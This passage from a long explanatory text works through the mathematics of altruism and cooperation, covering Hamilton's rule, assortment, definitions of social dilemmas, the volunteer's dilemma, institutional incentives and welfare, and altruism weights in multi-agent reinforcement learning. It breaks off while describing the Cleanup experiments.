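With five players and a multiplier of 3, the condition becomes −0.4 + 2.4 × assortment > 0, so cooperation spreads if assortment exceeds 1/6. The two groups meet this condition because their assortment is 0.2, which gives −0.4 + 2.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, the difference between 1.04 and 0.96.

In a public goods game of this form with n players and a multiplier of r, the assortment threshold is (n − r)/((n − 1)r). For a group of five, it falls from 1/6 to 1/16 if the multiplier rises from 3 to 4, and reaches zero at 5. With a multiplier of 0.5, each contribution makes the group poorer and the threshold is 2.25. Assortment can't exceed 1, so selection can't favour cooperation in that case. Van Veelen calls such behaviour "overly altruistic". In these games, altruism can therefore spread only if it raises the group's total, which the group-centred definition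 also requires.

Assortment can also be negative, with a minimum of −1/(n − 1) in groups of size n. *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) uses this to show that even weak altruism can fail. Suppose every group of five contains exactly one cooperator and the multiplier is 6. Each cooperator gets 0.2, more than it would get by defecting, but every defector gets 1.2. Defectors leave more offspring because they all benefit from a cooperator's contribution without making one, while cooperators receive nothing from other cooperators.

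The inequality is a version of Hamilton's rule, which Hamilton derived for help between relatives. Under that rule, altruism spreads if relatedness times the benefit to the recipient exceeds the cost to the helper. Here the cost is the private loss, the benefit is the external gain, and assortment replaces relatedness. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adapts the rule to autonomous machines, with productivity in place of offspring.

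### Where assortment comes from

Relatives are the most familiar source of assortment. Offspring that stay near their parents have relatives as neighbours, and some animals recognise their kin. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith discuss a stranger example, a parasitic fluke that lives in the livers of cows and sheep. To reach a new host, the flukes pass through a snail and then an ant. One fluke forms a cyst in the ant's brain, which makes the ant climb to the tip of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. The fluke in the brain dies, but the others reach their new host.

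In a simplified version of the life cycle, three random flukes enter a snail, each makes one copy of itself, and all six move into the same ant. If none of them is an altruist, no fluke enters the ant's brain, and each has a 10% chance of reaching a cow or sheep. If there is at least one altruist, one enters the brain and dies, and all the others reach a cow or sheep. Because each fluke arrives with its copy, an ant never contains just one altruist. In an ant with two, one dies and the other survives, so altruists have a 50% chance, compared with 10% for flukes in a group without any. Rare altruists therefore spread. If the six flukes were a random sample instead, a lone altruist would always die and altruism would disappear. Altruists don't take over completely, because once most ants contain them, a fluke does better by letting others enter the brain.

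Assortment doesn't require kinship, however. Fletcher and Doebeli imagine bacteria in which either of two unrelated genes can switch on the production of a helpful enzyme. An experimenter always pairs a carrier of one gene with a carrier of the other, and pairs defectors with defectors. Both genes spread, although no carrier helps another carrier of its own gene. Cooperators need help from others, but it doesn't matter which gene produces it. Tit-for-tat achieves something similar in randomly formed pairs, because it cooperates only with partners who cooperate.

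Migration between groups tends to break up assortment, and many biologists concluded that even modest migration would stop altruism from spreading. Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2012), in *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow*, trace this conclusion to models of pairwise interactions and simple public goods games. They allow more complex interactions within groups and find that strong altruism can spread when initially rare, at realistic group sizes and migration rates, if the altruism is conditional.

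### Group selection or inclusive fitness?

Biologists have long argued over whether to explain such cases by competition between groups or by the effects of individuals on their relatives. For the two groups of five, both accounts give the same result. On the group account, selection acts both within and between groups. Cooperators fall from 80% of the parents to 74% of the offspring in the first group, and from 20% to 9% in the second, but the first group produces 13 offspring and the second only 7. Cooperators therefore have 10.2 of the 20 offspring, or 51%. On the individual account, the average cooperator has 2.04 offspring and the average defector 1.96, which also gives cooperators 51%.

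Kerr and Godfrey-Smith showed that each description can be calculated from the other, so the two results agree. They argue that the individual-centred description makes it easier to see whether altruism is strong or weak, and so what will happen to it in randomly formed groups.

Sober and Wilson replied that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had misread them, and that they had never claimed individual-level explanations of altruism always miss its causes. They also saw no reason why someone who thinks in terms of groups couldn't use the individual payoffs α<sub>i</sub> and β<sub>i</sub>. If so, the distinction between strong and weak altruism doesn't belong to the individual account, and only seems to because of how Kerr and Godfrey-Smith assigned the symbols. This is a fair point, but it doesn't affect the mathematical equivalence.

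Whether a fluke's behaviour counts as strong altruism or as partly self-interested can depend on which stage of its life cycle we start counting from. Among six flukes in an ant, becoming an altruist always lowers a fluke's own chance of survival, so the behaviour is strong altruism in non-random groups of six. But we can also start with the three flukes in the snail and count how many of each one's two copies reach a cow or sheep. A fluke in a group without altruists has 0.2 successful copies on average, while a lone altruist has 1. Becoming the first altruist therefore increases a fluke's number of successful copies, which makes the behaviour partly self-interested in random groups of three.

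Fletcher and Doebeli warn against mistaking such accounting methods for causes. They write Hamilton's rule in a form that counts the contributor among the recipients of its own help. In the two groups of five, this form gives a "relatedness" of 0.36 instead of 0.2, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, so the result is 0.36 × 3 − 1 = 0.08, as before. Neither calculation explains why four cooperators ended up in the same group, which a biologist would need to find out.

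Van Veelen accepts both accounts but thinks the phrase "group selection" covers two different processes. In both, cooperators do worse than others in their group, while groups with more cooperators do better. Weak altruism can spread in randomly formed groups because the cooperator shares in the benefit, but strong altruism needs assortment. Someone trying to sustain cooperation would need to know which process is at work, because thoroughly mixing the groups would end strong altruism but not weak altruism.

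### When payoffs don't add up

In the public goods game, a contribution is worth the same however many others contribute. Van Veelen proves that Hamilton's rule gives the right direction of selection in any game with this property, for groups of any size. He also shows that the rule can fail when payoffs are non-linear, meaning that the effect of one player's cooperation depends on what the others do.

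His first counterexample is a prisoner's dilemma. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 3, two cooperators get 2.5 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing. Suppose that almost everyone cooperates and that assortment is 0.22. Cooperating with a cooperator lowers one's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the partner's by 2.5, so the rule yields 0.22 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 0.05, which means cooperation should be safe. Defection spreads anyway, because a rare defector meets a cooperator 78% of the time and another defector 22% of the time, for an average of 2.56, while the cooperators get 2.5. The rule gives the wrong answer because it counts a partner's defection as a loss of the full 2.5, which would leave a defector with 0.5 instead of the 1 it actually gets.

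With more than two players, even knowing the exact degree of assortment may not be enough. In van Veelen's three-player stag hunt, a defector always gets 0, and a cooperator gets 1 if all three cooperate and −1 otherwise. Suppose 18 players, half of them cooperators, form six groups in one of two ways:

| Cooperators in the group | Number of groups, first arrangement | Number of groups, second arrangement |
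|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |

Assortment is 1/3 in both arrangements. In the first, six cooperators get 1 and three get −1, so they average 1/3 and cooperation spreads. In the second, three get 1 and six get −1, so they average −1/3 and cooperation declines. The outcomes differ because assortment measures how often a cooperator meets one other cooperator, but a cooperator in this game gains only when it meets two at once.

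Many supporters of inclusive fitness don't accept that such cases violate Hamilton's rule. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* reports that they calculate costs and benefits by regression, fitting a straight line to the relation between individuals' genes and how many offspring they have. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, agrees that nothing can violate the rule if costs and benefits are defined this way. But Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, points out that the regression requires the offspring counts, which already show whether the behaviour has spread. If the true relation is a curve, the fitted costs and benefits also reveal little about why the behaviour spread or what would happen under other conditions.

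Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, proposes to settle the dispute by adding terms to the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the cost of cooperating with a defector is 1 and the benefit to the defector is 2. An added term covers the extra 0.5 that a cooperator gets when its partner also cooperates, weighted by the chance that the partner does so. In a population of almost all cooperators, that chance is close to 1, so the left side of the rule is 0.22 × 2 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.94. This is less than the cost, so the longer rule correctly implies that defectors can invade.

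Van Veelen argues more broadly that fitting a rule to data can't show that the rule is the right one. Even a rule with no social effects gets the direction of selection right when fitted by regression, yet nobody would use it to explain altruism. The right rule is the one whose terms match how the organisms affect each other. Allen notes that, like the old rule, the longer one doesn't predict the outcome when applied to data. The longer rule's advantage is that its costs and benefits describe the interaction.

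Group selection and inclusive fitness give the same prediction for the five-player game. For games with thresholds or teamwork, it is safest to calculate the average payoffs directly from the full list of groups.

### Can strong altruism spread in random groups?

Several models seem to break the rule that strong altruism dies out in random groups. *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism* simulates random groups of four in which an altruist gives up 0.1 units of fitness to add 0.2 to its companions' total. Selection still works against the altruistic gene, but neighbouring genes on the chromosome can make up for this because they benefit the whole group when its members differ. If inheritance rarely separates the altruistic gene from these neighbours, it can spread with them. In one series of simulations, it took over in 5 of 8,652 attempts. When genes were reshuffled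 frequently, it always disappeared quickly.

Chance can also help altruism spread. In *The role of the ecological scaffold*, Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) simulated microbes that improve their surroundings but take up nutrients 2% more slowly than their selfish neighbours. When nutrients were plentiful, a single altruistic mutant took over a selfish population in about 4 of 100,000 runs. When nutrients were so scarce that the selfish population shrank to about 16 cells, the mutant took over in about 4,400 of 100,000 runs, because chance outweighs a 2% handicap in such a small population. Chance could also turn an altruistic population selfish, and this was about twice as likely as the reverse. Altruism lasted only when the microbes lived in many small groups that mixed from time to time.

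Fontanari and Santos (2024), in *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model of temporarily formed random groups*, make a more direct challenge, since cooperation can succeed in their model without luck or helpful neighbouring genes. Each contribution is multiplied and shared among the other n − 1 members, so the contributor gets nothing back from it and cooperation is strong altruism at any multiplier. Groups form at random, and those with higher total payoffs have more offspring. If each offspring has one parent, cooperators die out, as Hamilton found. They also die out with two parents if the same individual can fill both roles. But if the parents must be two different members of the group, cooperators can win.

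In a group with four cooperators and one defector, the defector's mate is always a cooperator, however fit the defector is. Each offspring is equally likely to take after either parent, so on average at least half of the group's offspring will be cooperators. In a group of two, a cooperator and a defector have to mate with each other, so the defector has no advantage and cooperation spreads at any multiplier above 1.

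Larger groups need very large multipliers. Suppose there are five players, everyone starts with a fitness of 1, and cooperators contribute all of it. If half the population cooperates at first, cooperation takes over only when the multiplier exceeds 34.32. Cooperators who start out rare can spread only if the contribution is below 1/7, and at a contribution of 0.1 they also need a multiplier above 92. A multiplier of 3 is far below both thresholds. Fontanari and Santos suggest that enzymes might provide large enough benefits, because they can speed up chemical reactions by many orders of magnitude.

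The result is correct, but it doesn't contradict the Matessi-Jayakar proposition, which concerns how many copies of a behaviour each individual passes on. Payoffs no longer measure that under this mating rule, so cooperation is strong altruism in terms of payoffs but still increases the cooperator's number of descendants. Take groups of two, a contribution of 0.5 and a multiplier of 3. In a mixed pair, the cooperator's payoff is 0.5 and the defector's is 2.5, but their three offspring divide evenly on average, 1.5 for each behaviour. Two defectors have one offspring each. If one of them switched to cooperation, it would lose half its payoff but pass its behaviour on to 1.5 offspring instead of 1. If a defector with a cooperating partner switched, the number would rise from 1.5 to 2.

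## Does more cooperation always make the group better off?

Cooperation can spread through a population without making its members better off. With a multiplier of 0.5, each contribution to the public good produces only half of what was put in. Extra cooperation can also do harm in games where some cooperation is valuable. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 20, 11, 5 and 0 is still a prisoner's dilemma if the payoff for mutual cooperation falls from 11 to 9, because the order of the payoffs stays the same. Two defectors then receive a total of 10, a mixed pair 20 and two cooperators 18, so the first cooperator adds 10 to the total and the second reduces it by 2. If pairs form at random, the average payoff is highest when about 83% of players cooperate.

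With more than two players, theorists also disagree about which games count as dilemmas of cooperation in the first place.

### Defining a dilemma for many players

Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, study how much control a player has over the others' payoffs when a group plays the same game repeatedly. They need a definition that works for groups of any size. In the notation used earlier, where P<sub>k</sub> and Q<sub>k</sub> are the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector with k cooperating co-players, a game is a social dilemma if:

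- P<sub>k+1</sub> ≥ P<sub>k</sub> and Q<sub>k+1</sub> ≥ Q<sub>k</sub>: nobody loses when another member of the group cooperates;
- Q<sub>k+1</sub> > P<sub>k</sub>: in every mixed group, defectors earn more than cooperators;
- P<sub>n−1</sub> > Q<sub>0</sub>: everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

Hilbe and colleagues say that these conditions correspond to individual-centred altruism, but the third condition is new, and it excludes the game with a multiplier of 0.5. The first condition is also weaker than the original. It requires only that nobody loses from each further cooperator, while the original required every other member to gain.

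Peña and Nöldeke start from the external gain instead. They call an action cooperative if everyone gets a higher payoff when all cooperate than when all defect, and if the external gain is never negative and is positive at least once. Some members of the group may lose when an individual cooperates, as long as that individual's co-players don't lose in total. A game with a cooperative action is a dilemma if the population can settle at a level of cooperation that doesn't give the highest average payoff. A population has settled when a rare individual who behaves differently from everyone else does worse.

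The two definitions disagree about some games from earlier sections. With five players and a multiplier of 6, the public goods game meets all three of Hilbe and colleagues' conditions, although their own example keeps the multiplier below the number of players. Peña and Nöldeke don't count it as a dilemma, because everyone gains by contributing and the population settles at full cooperation, which is also the best outcome. The game with three flatmates and a small kitchen fails Hilbe and colleagues' first condition, because the second flatmate to clean gets in the first one's way. Peña and Nöldeke do count this game as a dilemma, because each flatmate who joins in helps the other two on balance, yet a population of such groups settles at about 22% cooperators.

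Even with two players, the number of games that count as dilemmas depends considerably on the definition. The four payoffs in a two-player game, if all different, can be ranked in 24 ways. Under Peña and Nöldeke's definition, three of these rankings are dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma, the snowdrift game and the stag hunt. By their count, eight are dilemmas under an earlier definition by the biologist Martin Nowak.

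### The volunteer's dilemma

Suppose a power cut hits a building with five flats, and one call to the electricity company is enough to get the fault repaired. The repair adds 3 to each household's payoff, and making a call subtracts 1 from the caller's. Further calls take up the callers' time but don't speed up the repair. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma.

| Volunteers | Each volunteer gets | Each other household gets | Group's total |
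|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

The first volunteer adds 14 to the total, and each later one subtracts 1. The game still meets Hilbe and colleagues' conditions: an extra call never hurts anyone else, volunteers earn less than households that don't call, and five calls are better than none. It also has a cooperative action by Peña and Nöldeke's definition, since the external gain is 12 for the first volunteer and 0 for the rest. Yet it meets none of the three definitions of altruism. It fails the strict individual-centred definition because a second call doesn't benefit the first caller, and the group-centred definition because that call lowers the total. It fails the focal-complement definition because the first volunteer gains 2 by calling.

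Hilbe and colleagues note that mutual cooperation is not the best outcome in this game. How far cooperation should go depends on whether the households can coordinate. If they can't, each decides independently, and we can suppose they all call with the same probability x. A household that calls gets 2 for certain. One that doesn't call gets 3 unless none of the other four calls, which happens with probability (1 − x)<sup>4</sup>. The two choices are equally good when 3(1 − (1 − x)<sup>4</sup>) = 2, which gives an x of about 0.24, and a population playing the game would settle at that value.

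| Arrangement | Share who volunteer | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Each household follows its own interest | 24% | 2 |
| All use the best common probability | 49% | 2.41 |
| Everyone calls | 100% | 2 |
| The group appoints one caller | 20% | 2.8 |

At the settled level, nobody calls in about a quarter of all power cuts, so a moderate increase in volunteering would help. But if a campaign persuaded everyone to call, the average household would be exactly as well off as before, because four unnecessary phone calls during every power cut would offset the benefit of avoiding the occasional long one. Appointing one caller leaves households better off than either, and it requires less volunteering than any other arrangement in the table.

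The harm comes from duplicated costs. Pires and Broom (2024), in *The rules of multiplayer cooperation in networks of communities*, compare ten multiplayer games and distinguish the volunteer's dilemma from a version of the snowdrift game in which cooperators split a single cost. In that snowdrift game, the same numbers give a total of 14 whether one household volunteers or all five do, because each extra volunteer only takes over part of the others' burden. Five people who clear a snowdrift together share the cost in this way, while five people who each phone to report it all bear the full cost of a call.

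### Too little cooperation and too much

Peña and Nöldeke ask whether populations generally settle at too little cooperation. They sort dilemmas by how the private gain from cooperating changes as more of the others cooperate. If the gain is never positive, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it starts positive and turns negative, the game is a snowdrift game, as in the power cut, where a call is worth making only if no one else has called. If it starts negative and turns positive, the game is a stag hunt.

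In a prisoner's dilemma, the population settles at no cooperation. Everyone would prefer universal cooperation, so the best level of cooperation for the group must be above zero.

In a snowdrift game, people gain by cooperating while cooperation is rare, so it increases until the average private gain falls to zero. At that point, one more act of cooperation leaves the person who performs it no worse off on average and still benefits the others. The social gain is therefore still positive, and more cooperation would raise the average payoff. The best level of cooperation is always higher than the level at which it settles (49% rather than 24% in the power cut), though full cooperation may still be too much.

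Stag hunts have two settled levels, none and full. With two players, full cooperation is always best, so the only danger is getting stuck at none. With three, Peña and Nöldeke found a stag hunt where a population can also get stuck at too much:

| Cooperators | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | – | 3.3 |

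If all three cooperate, each gets 1.1, and anyone who defected would get 1, so nobody has a reason to stop cooperating. But if each player cooperated with a probability of about 35%, the average payoff would be 1.15. The loss from excessive cooperation is only about 4%, and it disappears if the payoff for full cooperation rises from 1.1 to 1.2. The example proves that excessive cooperation is possible but gives no evidence that it is common.

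Too much cooperation is possible here because the second cooperator raises the first cooperator's payoff from 0 to 1 but lowers the remaining defector's from 2 to 1. Peña and Nöldeke prove that a stag hunt can't have too much cooperation if cooperating never harms any individual. In a stag hunt, the last player to join does at least as well by cooperating as by defecting. If nobody is ever harmed, a defector earns the most when all the others cooperate, and even then it would earn at least as much by joining them. A cooperator also earns the most when all the others cooperate. So no member of any group earns more than the members of a fully cooperative group, and no other group can have a higher total payoff.

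However, harm to individuals doesn't always lead to too much cooperation. In another stag hunt, voters choose between two options by majority, and only those who backed the winner receive anything. A vote that tips the result harms those on the losing side. But if the supporters of one option gain more from winning than the supporters of the other would, the average payoff is highest when everyone votes for that option.

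The group-centred definition also rules out excessive cooperation in every kind of game, because each additional cooperator must raise the group's total payoff. The individual-centred benefit condition does not guarantee this outside stag hunts, because it ignores what the cooperator loses. In the modified prisoner's dilemma that opened this section, the second cooperator raises its partner's payoff by 9 but loses 11 itself, so the total falls by 2.

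Some common situations fall outside all three classes. Suppose the electricity company sends a repair crew only if at least three of the five households call. The group's totals for zero to five calls are then 0, −1, −2, 12, 11 and 10. The private gain from calling is positive only for the household that makes the third call. A population can settle either at no calls or at a calling probability of about 62%, while the best common probability is about 88%. Cooperation is again too low, but one or two calls without a third are wasted. An agent that cooperates when too few others do therefore makes the group worse off, just as it does when it adds a fourth call to three.

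### Paying for cooperation

In all these games, nobody spends anything to persuade people to cooperate. Han, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cooperation versus social welfare* that the mechanisms that sustain cooperation often impose costs on individuals or institutions. A policy can therefore get people to cooperate and still leave them worse off once its costs are counted. In this literature, "social welfare" usually means the population's total payoff minus whatever an outside institution spends.

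Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, work out this quantity for public goods games and for donation games, in which a cooperator pays a cost to give its partner a larger benefit. In their model, an institution spends θ on each cooperator, and the cooperator's payoff rises by aθ. The efficiency a is below 1 if some of the money is lost on the way. For a public goods game with i cooperators in the population, welfare is

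i × [(r − 1)c − (1 − a)θ].

The first term in the bracket is the social gain from one contribution, and the second is the part of the reward that is lost. A reward that arrives in full has no direct effect on welfare, because the cooperator receives exactly what the institution pays.

With five players per group and a multiplier of 3, each contribution adds 2 to the total and costs the contributor 0.4. In a large population with random groups, the reward has to deliver at least 0.4 to make contributing worthwhile, so the institution must spend at least 0.4/a per cooperator. Whether this is worth it depends on the efficiency:

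| Efficiency a | Spending per cooperator | Lost on the way | Net gain per cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1/6 | 2.4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 3.6 | −1.6 |

At an efficiency of 0.1, the institution can get all five members of a group to contribute, but this produces a net loss of 8. The total would have been 0 if the institution had done nothing and everyone had defected. The break-even efficiency of 1/6 is also the assortment that cooperation needed to spread in this game. In both cases, the external gain multiplied by a fraction (the efficiency of the reward or the assortment) has to exceed the private loss.

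With punishment, the institution again spends θ, but on each defector, whose payoff falls by a multiple of that amount, âθ. Nobody receives what the defector loses, so each punishment lowers welfare by (1 + â)θ. Suppose a fine of 0.4 costs 0.4 to impose, and one of five players keeps defecting. The four contributions produce 8, and the fine and its enforcement use up 0.8, leaving 7.2. Rewarding the four contributors without losses would have left 8. But if the threat of a fine made all five contribute, the total would be 10, because the institution would have nobody to punish and the model includes no cost for monitoring.

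In Nguyen and colleagues' simulations, welfare was often highest with no punishment. Some punishment was best in a donation game where the benefit was 25 times the cost, but they report that this typically happens only when that ratio is exceptionally high. They also derive a condition under which rewards give higher welfare than punishments of the same strength. In a population of 100, with rewards and punishments equally efficient, the condition holds whenever the efficiency is at least about 0.09.

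### How large is the gap?

Many earlier studies of incentives looked for the cheapest reward that achieves a target level of cooperation. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the reward that maximises welfare. They prove that the welfare-maximising reward is either zero or close to the amount that cancels the defectors' advantage. When it isn't zero, it gets closer to that amount the more readily people copy those who earn more. A demanding cooperation target can require a larger reward than the one that maximises welfare, so meeting the target leaves welfare below its maximum.

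In a population of 100 with lossless rewards and very strong copying, their formulas imply that total welfare drops by about 40% as soon as the reward gives cooperators a clear advantage. This drop reflects a shorter transition, and nobody need be poorer, because the total covers only the period in which the population contains both cooperators and defectors. When neither has an advantage, that period is long and a lot of welfare accumulates. When cooperators have the advantage, they take over quickly, and the count stops just as everyone begins to enjoy full cooperation. The per-cooperator figures in the table above don't have this problem.

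An earlier paper, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), instead simulates a population for a fixed 50 generations. In each generation, 10,000 agents on a square grid play a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, and each copies the neighbour with the highest score. An agent scores 1 for mutual cooperation, 1.8 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 otherwise. An institution rewards cooperators who have few cooperating neighbours. Among the policies that brought cooperation above 90%, the one that cost the institution least paid about 2.6 per cooperator, and the one that produced the highest welfare paid about 3.0.

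In this simulation, the best policy for welfare was about 15% more generous than the cheapest one. This counts against judging a policy by its price, but not against aiming for more cooperation. The published curves rescale welfare to run from 0 to 1, so they show where it peaks but not how much welfare the population would lose under the cheaper reward.

The same paper finds that if a reward is worth more to the recipient than it costs the institution, welfare grows without limit as the reward increases. This follows from the assumption that handing out money creates value, so it would be true even if the rewards changed nobody's behaviour.

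### When players reward and punish each other

Individuals can provide incentives as well as institutions. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of cooperator to a prisoner's dilemma. Social punishers give up some of their own payoff to reduce a defector's, and social rewarders give up some of theirs to increase a cooperator's. Both compete with ordinary cooperators and defectors, and an institution can reward or penalise any of the four types.

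Peer punishment raised cooperation the most, but peer reward was better for welfare. The payoffs explain much of this. Punishment leaves both the punisher and the defector worse off. A reward that takes 1 from the giver and gives the recipient 3 creates a value of 2, so it is a second act of cooperation. A population made up entirely of punishers and one made up entirely of rewarders would both have a cooperation rate of 100%, with nobody to punish, but the rewarders would be better off by 2 per player in every encounter.

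The institution did best by supporting the players who rewarded or punished others, which improved both cooperation and welfare. Subsidising ordinary cooperators had little effect. When the institution used penalties instead, only penalising defectors worked consistently. Penalising punishers and rewarders reduced both cooperation and welfare, because it removed the incentives those players had been providing.

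### What a cooperation rate measures

Cooperation and welfare often rise and fall together. *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions* (2026) describes a model in which play moves between a more valuable and a less valuable public goods game. Welfare rose when cooperation rose, and fell to zero when cooperation collapsed. This is expected when every contribution adds to the group's total payoff and nobody pays for incentives. In the five-player game with a multiplier of 3, a group's total payoff is exactly 10 times its cooperation rate, so we can calculate either number from the other.

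Han and colleagues argue that people who design interventions should aim primarily at social welfare, not at cooperation alone, because hidden costs often make the two diverge. The volunteer's dilemma adds a reason unrelated to the cost of incentives. A cooperation rate is the share of choices that were cooperative, regardless of where they were made. Suppose five buildings with five flats each have lost power, and five of the 25 households call to report it. The cooperation rate is 20% wherever the callers live. If there is one caller in each building, the total payoff across the buildings is 70. If all five callers live in the same building, the total is only 10, because the other four buildings get nothing.

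The second arrangement also has the most assortment. Grouping cooperators helps altruism spread in a public goods game, but here it puts all the volunteers together, so four of them are redundant. In a public goods game with a fixed multiplier, rearranging the cooperators would change who benefits but not the total.

The difference matters to anyone who uses a cooperation rate to train or evaluate artificial agents. Suppose each flat had a software assistant that could report the power cut. An assistant rewarded for every cooperative act would call even if it had been notified that a neighbour's assistant had already done so. One rewarded for the change in the building's total payoff would call only if it had received no such notice.

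## How is concern for others built into an artificial agent?

Most designers of cooperative agents give the agent a quantity to maximise rather than a rule about when to cooperate. For example, a software assistant that maximises its building's total payoff will report a power cut only when its call would raise that total. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers who want the agent to take others into account add the others' rewards to its own.

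Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, report that multi-agent learning commonly expresses altruism as maximising the sum of everyone's payoffs. Unlike altruism in biology, this requires no sacrifice. In the public goods game with five players and a multiplier of 6, an agent that maximises the sum will contribute, but so will a selfish one, because it gets back more than one unit for each unit it contributes. Altruism in this sense is a property of the agent's objective, so it is closer to psychological altruism than to the individual-centred, group-centred and focal-complement definitions, which all include a cost.

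### Mixing an agent's payoff with the group's

The simplest method uses an altruism weight w between 0 and 1. The agent maximises

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × group's total payoff.

The total already includes the agent's own payoff, so this is the same as its own payoff plus w times the summed payoff of the others. An agent with a weight of 0 is selfish, and one with a weight of 1 counts everybody equally. When the agent switches from defecting to cooperating, its objective changes by

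private gain + w × external gain.

With five players and a multiplier of 3, this is −0.4 + 2.4w, which is positive when w is greater than 1/6. Assortment had to exceed the same threshold for cooperation to spread in this game, because the condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with w in place of assortment. Assortment raises cooperators' payoffs, whereas an altruism weight changes only the agent's objective, so contributing still lowers the agent's own payoff by 0.4. An agent with w above 1/6 would contribute even if all four of the others defected, which leaves it open to exploitation.

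At a weight of 1, an agent cooperates exactly when the social gain is positive, which is the benefit condition of group-centred altruism. Lower weights are stricter, because the others must gain more for the agent to accept the same loss. However, no weight protects individual members of the group. In the small kitchen, the second flatmate to clean loses 1.5 and adds 2.5 to the combined payoff of the other two. A flatmate with a weight above 0.6 would therefore join in, even though this lowers the first cleaner's payoff. The method does rule out wasteful help. With a multiplier of 0.5, a contributor loses more than the others gain in total, so an agent won't contribute at any weight up to 1.

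### How much concern does a game require?

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure a game by how much concern for others it requires. Each player's objective is its own payoff plus α times the group's total payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which some outcome with the highest possible total is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing its choice alone.

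When a player would gain by abandoning the best outcome for the group, the "appeal factor" of that deviation is the player's gain divided by the group's loss. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor. If several outcomes tie for best, it is the smallest of their largest appeal factors. In the five-player game, a player who stops contributing gains 0.4 and reduces the group's total payoff by 2, so the level is 0.2. For any public goods game with n players and a multiplier r between 1 and n, the level is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

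A selfishness level of 0.2 describes the same agent as an altruism weight of 1/6. An objective of own payoff plus 0.2 times the total gives the agent's own payoff a weight of 1.2 and everyone else's a weight of 0.2, which is a sixth as much. Apt and Schäfer list four such scales and show how to convert between them. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses a fifth, the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep, while passing the rest to the others, if everyone is still to prefer cooperation. The five-player game has a different threshold on each scale:

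| Objective | Threshold for contributing |
|---|---|
| Own payoff + α × total | α = 0.2 |
| (1 − w) × own payoff + w × total | w = 1/6 |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average of all players | β = 0.5 |
| (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × sum of the others | δ = 1/7 |
| s × own payoff + (1 − s) × average of the others | s = 0.6 |

An "altruism level of 0.5" therefore means little without its formula. The last row can also describe players who actually share their payoffs. If each player keeps 60% of its payoff and gives 10% to each of the other four, even players who care only about their own final payoff have no reason to stop contributing.

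The selfishness level rises with the number of players and falls as the multiplier grows, which Apt and Schäfer note is consistent with experiments on people. The rise has a limit, however. With a multiplier of 3, for example, the required altruism weight never exceeds 1/3 no matter how large the group is, because the contributor loses at most the 1 it contributed, while the others' combined gain approaches 3.

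A low selfishness level means that the best outcome would be stable once the group had reached it, but the group may not reach it. In the building with five flats, the selfishness level is zero because a single call is already an equilibrium among selfish households, but households that can't coordinate often fail to reach that outcome. In the small kitchen, a weight of 0.4 is enough to keep all three flatmates cleaning. But if only one of them cleans at first, even a weight of 0.5 won't get the other two to join, because the second cleaner needs a weight of 0.6.

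Apt and Schäfer also find games with an infinite selfishness level, including the tragedy of the commons, in which each player chooses how much of a shared resource to use. When total use is at the level that maximises the total payoff, a player who takes slightly more clearly gains, while the total payoff hardly changes. The smaller the extra amount, the larger the ratio of private gain to social loss, so only a weight of exactly 1 makes the best outcome stable.

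Even partial altruism can bring a group close to the best possible total. Suppose five herders share a pasture, and each unit of grazing is worth 1 minus the total amount grazed. Selfish herders get about 56% of the best possible total. They would get 94% with an altruism weight of 0.5 and more than 99% with a weight of 0.9.

### Why full sharing can be hard to learn

These thresholds assume that agents already know the consequences of their actions. Learning agents have to discover them, and sharing rewards can make this harder. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes a team in which one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful. If both receive the same team reward, neither can tell which action earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

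Researchers often use a computer game called Cleanup to test cooperation. Agents earn a point for each apple they pick, but apples stop growing if a nearby river gets too dirty, and cleaning the river earns nothing. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2023) trained six agents in three teams of two. Each agent's reward was a mixture of its own points, its team's average and the average of all six agents.

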